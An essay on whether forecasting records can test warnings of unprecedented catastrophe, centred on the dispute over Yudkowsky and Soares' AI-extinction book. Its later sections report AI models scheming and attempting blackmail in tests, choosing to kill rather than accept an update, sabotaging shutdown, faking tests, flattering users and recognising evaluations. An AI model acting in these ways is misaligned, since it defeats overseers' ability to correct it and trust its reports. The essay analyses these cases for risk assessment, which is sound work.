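# Should warnings of unprecedented catastrophe be judged by near-term forecasting records?

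## What a forecasting record can show about an event that has never happened

A one-shot catastrophe is a disaster that has no close precedent and would leave people little or no chance to learn from it and try again. Human extinction is the extreme case. Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists and philosophers have warned of several such disasters, including a nuclear war that ends civilization, an engineered pandemic, and an artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Nobody can check these warnings in the usual way, by counting how often the event has happened before, so much of the argument about them concerns a substitute, the near-term record, which is how well a person's or a theory's predictions about the next months or years have turned out.

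People who ask for a forecasting record want those who warn of catastrophe to write down what they expect to see by the end of next year, so that everyone can check it. They reason that someone who understands a process well enough to know that it ends in disaster ought to know something about its earlier stages. The usual reply is that the event that would settle the matter comes only once, and by then it is too late. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave this reply its classic form in *Existential Risks*, where he argued that societies can see what happens with ordinary hazards, limit the damage and learn, but cannot do so with extinction. He added in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect.

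People who demand a forecasting record and those who reply to them often argue about different things, because a record can test either the theory or the forecaster. A test of the theory checks a prediction that follows from the argument for the catastrophe. If an engineer argues that a dam will fail because water is seeping under its foundations, other engineers can measure the seepage. A test of the forecaster checks a person's skill on other questions, such as elections or oil prices, to decide how far to trust them on the catastrophe, and it may not test the argument. Whether to act on a warning is a separate question. A town that evacuates the valley because the dam has a one-in-ten chance of failing was not wrong to do so if the dam then holds.

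Much of the dispute comes from confusing a forecaster's record with the argument for the catastrophe. Some critics reject the argument because the person making it wrongly predicted the last election, though the argument had nothing to do with elections. Some defenders make a similar mistake when they cite successful technology forecasts as support for the catastrophe, since people who expect no catastrophe made the same forecasts.

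### Testing the theory

The demand for advance predictions owes much to the philosopher of science Karl Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that the contrast between Einstein's relativity and the psychoanalysis of Freud and Adler impressed him early. Relativity implied that massive bodies deflect light, which seemed highly improbable under Newtonian physics, and Arthur Eddington's 1919 measurements could have contradicted it. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict psychoanalysis. He therefore made falsifiability, a theory's incompatibility with some possible observation, the mark of science. He also wanted the criteria of refutation fixed beforehand, because people find it easy to rescue a theory afterwards. He thought Marxism began as a science and stopped being one when its adherents explained away each failed prediction with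 a new assumption.

A claim of danger that nobody can test may still be true, and its denial cannot be tested either. Untestability therefore does not by itself favour the sceptic, but it is a reason not to hold either view with great confidence.

Most warnings also come as probabilities, and no single outcome strictly falsifies a probability above 0 and below 1. If a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance and the day stays dry, the dry day does not contradict the forecast, which allowed for one dry day in ten. Even a long run of outcomes does not strictly falsify a probability. A fair coin lands heads twenty times in succession about once in a million attempts, so twenty heads are logically compatible with a fair coin. Popper saw this as a serious difficulty for his own account. He proposed that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as ruled out, which would lead them to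 drop the fair-coin hypothesis in practice. But this rule needs a run of similar trials, and a one-shot catastrophe supplies at most one.

Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, does better here because it asks for a comparison and gives an answer in degrees. The quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio: how probable an observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. With belief expressed as odds, the rule is one multiplication:

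new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A theory of danger might start with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. An observation next year might have probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.6 if it is false. If the observation occurs, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, and the odds rise to 1.5 to 4, about 27%. If it does not occur, the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or one quarter, and the odds fall to 1 to 16, about 6%. The table adds two other cases with the same starting point.

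| Probability if the theory is true | Probability if it is false | Belief after seeing it | Belief after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% |

In the top row, success adds seven points and failure subtracts fourteen. This is fair to the theory because success was more likely to begin with (a 66% chance, averaging over both hypotheses), and the two changes cancel once each is weighted by its probability. A correct prediction adds little support for a theory when the other side also thought the outcome fairly likely.

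In the bottom row, a correct prediction doesn't change the probability of the danger theory, however impressive the prediction is. Someone might predict the price of a component five years ahead to within a few percent. If people who reject the danger theory would have given that price the same probability, the success is not evidence about the danger. It may be evidence that the person is good at forecasting prices, which is a test of the forecaster rather than the theory.

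Weak evidence can accumulate. Four independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 5, which raises a probability of 20% to 56%. This calculation requires the observations to be independent. Four predictions that all come true because one trend continued amount to little more than one prediction.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also evidence, and its strength depends on how soon the theory led people to expect the event. Suppose someone gives a theory a 20% chance of being right, and the rival theory puts the chance of disaster within a decade at 0.1%. If the first theory puts that chance at 10%, a decade without disaster lowers the person's belief in it only to about 18%. If it puts the chance at 90%, the same decade lowers that belief to about 2%. Survival alone is therefore a weak test of a warning about a modest risk over a long period,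 and a better test has to come from other parts of the argument.

It is harder to estimate how probable the observation is if the theory is false than if it is true, because that depends on what the theory's opponents believe instead. The opponents should therefore supply that number. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, proposed that rival camps write down both probabilities before the evidence comes in, as "reputational bets". For example, sceptics might put a 10% chance on a study finding that expertise clearly helps with forecasts more than 25 years out, and optimists 50%. Such a finding would favour the optimists five to one and raise an undecided reader's confidence in their view from 50% to 83%. Without the finding, that confidence would fall to 36%. Reviewers would mark down anyone who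 backed out of the bet without a testable reason, so the procedure would penalise the kind of evasion Popper complained of in the Marxists.

### Testing the forecaster

Grading a forecaster takes many questions with known answers, and much past forecasting doesn't provide them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much of value from them. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be scored because its makers never said how accurate "reliable" had to be. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so we can't tell whether those who were wrong had been confident or unsure.

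Once there are probabilities, two rules do most of the grading. Let f be the probability that the forecaster gave, and let x be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is

(f − x)²

so a forecaster who gave 90% to an event that happened scores 0.01, and one who gave 90% to an event that did not happen scores 0.81. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. The logarithmic score is

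−ln(f) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − f) if it does not

so 80% on an event that fails to happen scores −ln(0.2), or 1.61, where a more cautious 30% would have scored 0.36. The rules differ most over confident errors. Going from 90% to 99% on something that does not happen raises the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic score doubles from 2.30 to 4.61. At 100% the logarithmic penalty is infinite. Both rules are in daily use: according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its counterpart Metaculus the logarithmic one. Some authors reverse the signs so that higher is better, and a bare score means little until one knows the convention.

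Statisticians favour these two because both are "proper". Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a proper rule as one under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test, including one that *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists, the absolute difference between the forecast f and the outcome x. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected loss of 0.42 if they say 70% and only 0.30 if they say 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the same person's expected loss is 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%.

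A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Calibration is necessary for trust, but it is easy to overrate. Where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Tetlock and colleagues therefore split the Brier score into calibration and "refinement", the skill of sorting events that will happen from events that won't, and a good record needs both.

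The best-known evidence on how accurately people forecast comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts about political and economic events for almost twenty years. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, retain or strengthen its position at the next election. The forecasts covered periods of one to 25 years. But Muehlhauser notes that when Tetlock published his results in 2005, hardly any forecasts beyond five years had reached their end dates, so the findings apply to forecasts of roughly one to five years.

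Those findings were unflattering, though less so than their reputation suggests. Experts forecasting in their own field struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past frequencies on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead. Many readers came away believing that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock was partly responsible, since an article he co-wrote for *Foreign Policy*, quoted in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*, rated most experts "only marginally better" than the chimps at five years. Tetlock and colleagues have since pointed out that the project never showed experts to be no better than chance, and that it had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile. When Muehlhauser went back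 to the scores, he found that accuracy declined less over five years than he had assumed from hearing people cite the result.

The idea of the superforecaster comes from Tetlock's next project. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Superforecasters are the generalists with the best records in that tournament and later contests. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that selecting such people improves accuracy by 25 to 40%, compared with 8 to 12% for training.

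That record covers a narrow range of questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes questions that mostly looked more than a month and less than a year ahead, and that the organisers chose so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. A high rank on them is good evidence of skill with moderately likely events in the near future. Whether it is also evidence of skill with probabilities as low as one in a thousand is disputed. *How feasible is long range forecasting* compares superforecasters' accuracy about 125 and about 375 days before questions closed. It suggests that the figures are compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy over longer spans, but says that nobody can know.

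There is better evidence on long-range forecasts for two topics. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which would see their borders change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, specialists beat both well-educated non-specialists and the historical base rate, and their average Brier score (lower is better) rose only from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-specialists. On borders, the error grew two and a half times as fast, and specialists had no advantage.

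The study is small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of being right, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The answer scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero, which makes the data nearly useless for telling a small risk from a tiny one. I would not rely much on the exact figures, but the difference between the two topics matters for any argument from track records, because how quickly foresight faded, and who had it, depended on the subject.

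The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, and the results show how much a record on rare events can depend on a single outcome. The proliferation specialists put the chance at 5% within ten years, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists have the better score. But when Tetlock and colleagues rescored everyone against an imaginary history with a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007, the specialists had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. For the hundred years to 2097, the two groups gave nearly the same estimates, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help in choosing between them on that question.

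To apply a forecasting record to a new subject, an analyst has to decide what the new event resembles. A reference class is the set of similar past cases whose frequencies an analyst uses to estimate an event's probability. Car insurers, for example, use accidents among similar drivers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) arrange events along a spectrum by how well this method works. The spectrum starts with coin tosses, followed by car accidents, where the choice of data might shift an estimate by 20%. Political events are further along, such as a Greek exit from the euro, which Tetlock has suggested an analyst could count among failed negotiations, treaty withdrawals or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor place human extinction through AI beyond the far end because they think it has no usable reference class.

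Anyone who grades the forecaster faces the same difficulty. Suppose, they write, that someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announces without evidence that aliens will land within a year. The announcement should not make anyone think a landing is more likely, because skill at forecasting elections gives no reason to expect skill at forecasting alien landings.

Forecasters can sometimes estimate the risk of an event without precedent. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones, and the physics connecting size to frequency lets them extrapolate. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any comparable basis for extrapolation exists for AI.

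Tetlock and colleagues answer, on behalf of those who trust track records, that giving the best forecasters zero weight means being certain that an abrupt break has made the past completely uninformative. People who deal in certainties, the argument continues, tend to forecast badly. I think this is a good reason to give the best forecasters some weight, but it doesn't establish how much. The alien example suggests that for some events the weight should be very small, especially when the forecaster gives no reasons that others can examine.

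### Judging the decision

Whether to act on a warning depends on what people can know when they have to choose. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because given what was known at the time there was some chance of disaster, and people can only base a decision on the best estimate they have. The atmosphere's survival therefore does not show that it was foolish to worry.

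By the usual calculation, a precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p is worth buying on average when p × L is greater than C. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, the precaution is worth buying at any probability above 0.1%, so the choice is the same whether the true figure is 5% or 20%. If the loss is only ten times the cost, the threshold is 10%, and the choice depends on which of those figures is right. A near-term forecasting record can affect this calculation only by changing the estimate of p.

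Governments face a further requirement because their decisions impose burdens on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to use, but point out that governments must still prioritise, and do not spend much on defence against alien invasion. Their main argument is that legitimacy requires officials to explain why they are restricting what people may do, and that a number based on a forecaster's hunch does not provide such an explanation. Bostrom's reasoning supports acting sooner, because waiting for evidence that would satisfy everyone is the reactive approach he thinks unworkable for extinction. A forecasting record cannot resolve this disagreement about how much justification governments owe the public before imposing burdens on it.

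## The dispute over whether the case for AI extinction can be tested

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that people who build a superintelligence will, by default, lose control of it. Two months later three critics replied that nobody can test the theory behind this prediction.

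### Strange preferences and a single attempt

Developers train a modern AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network towards whatever scores better in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this produces behaviour that scores well but does not determine what the system ends up wanting. They mainly compare this to evolution. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, but led them to Oreos when they had the technology to make them. An AI might likewise have preferences that make it helpful in training but lead it to act differently once it has more options. He and Yudkowsky expect the preferences of a mature AI to be nearly impossible to predict and almost certain to differ from ours.

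They also argue that engineers will get only one attempt. Before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After that point, it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it. On this view, good behaviour during testing offers limited reassurance, because the AI does not yet have the options that would reveal its goals.

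### The charge that the theory explains everything afterwards

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a financial interest in the book being wrong. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make the claims false.

Barnett and colleagues concede that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory with consequences for the systems people already use. They call a theory about how training shapes AI "functionally unfalsifiable" if it yields predictions only about future superintelligent machines. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about AI long before language models, the text-predicting systems behind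 today's chatbots. According to Barnett and colleagues, the two foresaw neither the rise of these systems nor how easily developers would get AI this capable to behave in a friendly way, and they have since maintained that their theory was compatible with both.

One prediction from the same school of thought came early, in 2008, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs would tend to gain resources, preserve their goals and prevent people from shutting them down. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, later got a model to sabotage a shutdown mechanism and cited his paper. But the AI researcher Neel Nanda investigated and found that the models were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do. Confused models might sabotage the mechanism whether or not Omohundro was right, so the result has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

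Yudkowsky's successful predictions have made his view more credible than that of people who thought human-level AI was impossible in their lifetimes. But Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to become very powerful, so those successes don't favor his view over theirs.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. Barnett and colleagues therefore think that it resembles a child's upbringing more than evolution, and that developers mostly get what they train for. A commenter on the essay's forum version replied that developers do not use this fine control in practice, but choose a simple measure of success, partly by intuition, and see what results. Researchers can gather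 evidence on this part of the dispute today by comparing what developers intended with what a trained model does in unfamiliar situations.

### What today's AI systems can show

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from existing systems. In an online supplement to the book, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they list six incidents:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model from the company Anthropic, schemed, attempted blackmail and tried to write self-spreading malware in tests.
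- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a human rather than accept an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests.
- Grok, from the company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide.

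They think these behaviours are what one should expect if AIs have "alien drives", and are hard to reconcile with the view that AIs are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all distinctly human, so these examples better support the theory that AIs have human drives. They note that Hitler was a real person, and add that such behaviour is rare in AIs.

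Forum user S.K. offered a better candidate for an alien drive. GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it online. S.K. believes that some Claude models share the obsession and that nobody can easily explain it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes the blackmail mainly to training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. This supports the critics, because it suggests that the model was imitating a character that people had written. It also means that training gave the model a trait Anthropic did not want. Anthropic published this explanation about a year after releasing the model.

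The likelihood ratio clarifies what the incidents can support. The table starts with equal belief in three hypotheses, and the probabilities in its second column are invented for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Chance of incidents like these | Belief after seeing them | Belief if none had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs have strange drives | 0.9 | 43% | 11% |
| AIs have human-like drives | 0.9 | 43% | 11% |
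| AIs are easy to make nice | 0.3 | 14% | 78% |

With these numbers, the incidents are evidence against the optimistic hypothesis, as Yudkowsky and Soares maintain, but do not help distinguish strange drives from human ones. The last column matters for the charge of untestability, because anyone who counts the incidents as support must accept that a record without them would have been evidence against the theory. By citing the incidents, Yudkowsky and Soares commit themselves to a theory that evidence about present systems could have weakened. One reader of the exchange suspected that they would not have changed their minds had none of the incidents occurred. If so, the incidents cannot be part of their reason for believing the theory.

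It is also unclear how much the difference between alien and human drives matters. Barnett and colleagues think it matters a great deal, since anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that resemble humans morally. S.K. replies that if AIs have human drives, aligning them may be no easier than preventing the Germans from embracing Nazism. A human with unlimited power would worry most people. The question relevant to extinction is whether an AI's preferences would be safe if nobody could stop it, and evidence that its faults look familiar doesn't answer that.

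Forecasters also deserve little credit for predicting the cheating incidents. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' forum post traced the problem to a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres. Anyone who knew that literature would have expected later systems to exploit badly designed rewards, whatever they thought about extinction.

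Chatbots' good behaviour is harder to interpret. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and hardly anyone catches one plotting against humanity, which Barnett and colleagues take as direct evidence against the book. In the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI whose odd drives happen to favour helping would behave alike in ordinary use. Developers repeatedly train chatbots until they sound friendly, so friendly talk reveals little about their underlying drives.

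Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would justify suspecting anyone. A coworker who brings in cookies could be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The example is persuasive because people know from long experience that coworkers rarely poison anyone. Nobody has such experience with superintelligent AI, and the two sides disagree about what to assume without it.

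If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AIs would behave well with or without dangerous hidden drives, then good behaviour should barely change anyone's mind. Suppose the probability of friendly behaviour is 0.95 if AIs have such drives and 0.99 if they do not. Someone who began 50% confident that AIs have them would fall only to 49%. But suppose that, before chatbots existed, people who held the theory would have given only a 50% chance that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly. Then the same observation should have lowered that person's confidence to about 34%. How much to update depends on what the theory implied in advance, so the accusation of after-the-fact fitting matters more than the argument about human and alien drives. Without a probability written down at the time, each side can choose the number that suits it.

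Yudkowsky and Soares would rather look at strange, high-pressure situations, where an AI that wants to help should act differently from one that only appears to. That is sensible, but S.K. points out that the most advanced models can probably tell when researchers are testing them. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its behaviour is not evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

### Predicting the end without the path

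Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an outcome can be predicted without predicting the stages that lead to it. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their example of an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Their allies often use the example of a chess spectator who cannot predict the next move of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, but can still be sure that it will win. Similarly, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a billion billion (one half to the power of sixty).

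These examples show that someone can know how a process will end without being able to predict what will happen next year. In an earlier online debate, Barnett had called this argument a cop-out because forecasts usually get worse as they reach further ahead. That is generally true, but there are many exceptions.

His better objection was that the examples depend on knowledge nobody has about AI. People have watched ice melt countless times, and physicists measured the half-life on other atoms of the same kind. Confidence in Stockfish rests on its past games. Chess ratings turn such results into a forecast: a player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

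1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, which is about 91% for a lead of 400. Nobody can calculate a rating for a superintelligence in a contest with humanity. Barnett also asked why anyone should picture a contest at all, with every AI on one side, every human on the other, and AIs that want to win. Yudkowsky and Soares have to establish these things by argument, and the chess example assumes them.

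Processes with predictable endpoints usually have some predictable stages too. When an ice cube is melting in hot water, halfway through the cube is smaller and the water is cooler. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month, but may not be able to say what colour it is. So it is fair to ask what Yudkowsky's theory implies about the preferences of the next generation of AI systems, or about how well safety methods carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones. It is unfair to ask him for the date of the next breakthrough or the revenue of AI companies, because his theory does not concern them.

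A reviewer in Lawfare identified three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is (giving an AI the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Near-term evidence bears most directly on the third question, on which the two sides disagree. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut off but could not take over the world. They argue that developers will notice and fix problems during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think such fixes may stop working once AI crosses from "before" to "after".

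Both sides give some indication of what evidence they would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares point to behaviour in extreme situations, but they warn in the supplement that lessons from present systems may not transfer, because a new method could replace today's or AIs could start modifying themselves. Barnett and colleagues cite the rarity of AI plots, which implies that frequent plots in ordinary use would count against their view. Neither text contains a threshold or a probability.

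A possible test would use successive generations of AI. Before a company releases a more capable model, each side could write down the probability that the previous model's safety methods will work on the new one without new fixes. If the critics said 80% and the authors 40%, a success would favour the critics by two to one and a failure would favour the authors by three to one. A dozen such results would show fairly well whether the methods keep working as AI improves. The last step would remain untested, since every trial would happen before the gap.

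Persuading someone on one side to adopt the other side's estimate would take a lot of evidence. Barnett once put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and he understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development. Moving from 20% to 80% requires a combined likelihood ratio of 16, which is equivalent to four independent observations that each favour the same side by two to one.

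### The search for something to bet on

Yudkowsky had already tried to find such observations with Paul Christiano, a critic who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. Christiano shared many of Yudkowsky's concerns but expected events to unfold differently. In late 2021 he offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. He wanted their predictions on record so that five years later they would not both be saying that events looked like evidence for their own view.

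Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly hard to disagree about the near future. Yudkowsky said that in his own story, business continues as usual until the world starts to end sharply, while in Christiano's, smooth growth continues until it ends the world smoothly. The next few years look much alike in both stories, and both men would forecast them by extending current trends. Christiano also had views about investment and profits, but Yudkowsky had not tried to become an expert on those and was more interested in what AI could do. When they discussed romantic chatbots and machine translation, Yudkowsky often said only that a development would not surprise him, which gave Christiano no probability to bet against.

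Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't usefully bet on some of their real disagreements. Yudkowsky thought it less likely than Christiano did that the world economy would double within a four-year period before the end of the world. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky could win only when the end was too close for another four years of growth.

Christiano suggested collecting many small disagreements. If Yudkowsky gave five surprising developments a 20% chance each and Christiano gave them 5%, and none of them happened, Christiano would deserve some credit. If the five were independent, the likelihood ratio in his favour would be (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4. They never assembled such a set, but they did find one clear disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

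Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's olympiad would be able to win a gold medal at it. Christiano put the chance at 8%, having raised it after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. The stakes were credit, not money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would receive one bit of credit, a likelihood ratio of 2, because he had given the event twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would receive about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92%, only slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%.

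Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model on the same problems without entering. The deadline caused some confusion because both men had at one point spoken of the end of 2025. Christiano explained on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and he confirmed the result.

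Yudkowsky won because his forecast was less wrong than Christiano's, but both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, as had the participants in a large forecasting tournament held in 2022. Yudkowsky's 16% gives a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 8% gives 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. A commenter on Christiano's post had said at the time that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. If the commenter was right, the result was not a special success for Yudkowsky's theory, since many people who did not share it would have done better.

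Christiano had written beforehand that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, from 30% to about 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. His view of takeoff has some bearing on the book, because a hard takeoff would leave less time between "before" and "after" for the corrections that Barnett and colleagues count on.

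But he also warned that the wager was mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It provided little evidence about whether AI progress is continuous in areas that attract heavy investment, since few people had invested in theorem-proving. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that both systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve. Both failed on the sixth, which was much harder than anything an AI had solved. The medal was therefore weaker evidence of a sudden jump than Christiano had expected.

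None of this concerned an AI's preferences. A safe AI and a dangerous one would be about equally likely to win a gold medal, so the result can affect an estimate of extinction risk only indirectly, by changing estimates of how soon powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will improve. Yudkowsky earned some credit for forecasting AI's abilities, but on only one question.

### False alarms and Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

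Ben Landau-Taylor bases a different objection on the history of warnings in general. His *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) describes a century of popular predictions that technology was about to destroy civilization, the latest of them about AI. He thinks people give an apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then lose interest. In his account, careful thinkers describe a danger that is possible in principle, and popularizers then say it is coming soon. The careful thinkers include caveats, so events never prove them wrong. He notes that Yudkowsky avoids giving dates.

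His earliest case also counts against the claim that endpoints are easier to predict than paths. After the First World War, politicians and writers expected ever more destructive weapons and the bombing of cities. They were largely right about that path but wrong about where it would end. The British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air, but it survived. By Landau-Taylor's estimate, the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, a share similar to that of the Thirty Years' War, and Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations within about a decade.

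A list of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose seven earlier warnings resembled the warning about AI and all seven failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a frequency from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. The next warning would then have a 1 in 9 chance, or 11%, of being correct, which is far below what Yudkowsky believes but far too high to ignore. Even this figure depends on treating the warnings as similar cases, although their mechanisms have little in common. The list also could never have included a correct warning of extinction, because nobody would have been left to compile it. Landau-Taylor himself says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

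People who accuse AI researchers of crying wolf often mix up different kinds of statement. When OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. A call to regulate models above a certain size isn't a prediction that those models will kill anyone. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043. Yudkowsky refuses to give dates, so his forecast can't fail by missing a deadline, but he also can't earn any credit as the years pass.

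Yudkowsky did make dated predictions when he was younger. Around 1999, when he was about 20, he expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, cited these predictions in arguing that people concerned about AI were deferring to Yudkowsky too much. Other critics add that he dismissed neural networks and underestimated how much computing power AI would need.

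Yudkowsky answers that his early judgment that AI would matter enormously has held up well, and that he did better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about how suddenly AI would advance. One of his defenders also complained that some critics refuse to count Yudkowsky's successes because he attached no probabilities to them, but count his failures, which often had none either. The complaint is fair, but a consistent standard wouldn't give him a strong record. His record is mixed if vague predictions count, and contains little besides the olympiad wager if they don't.

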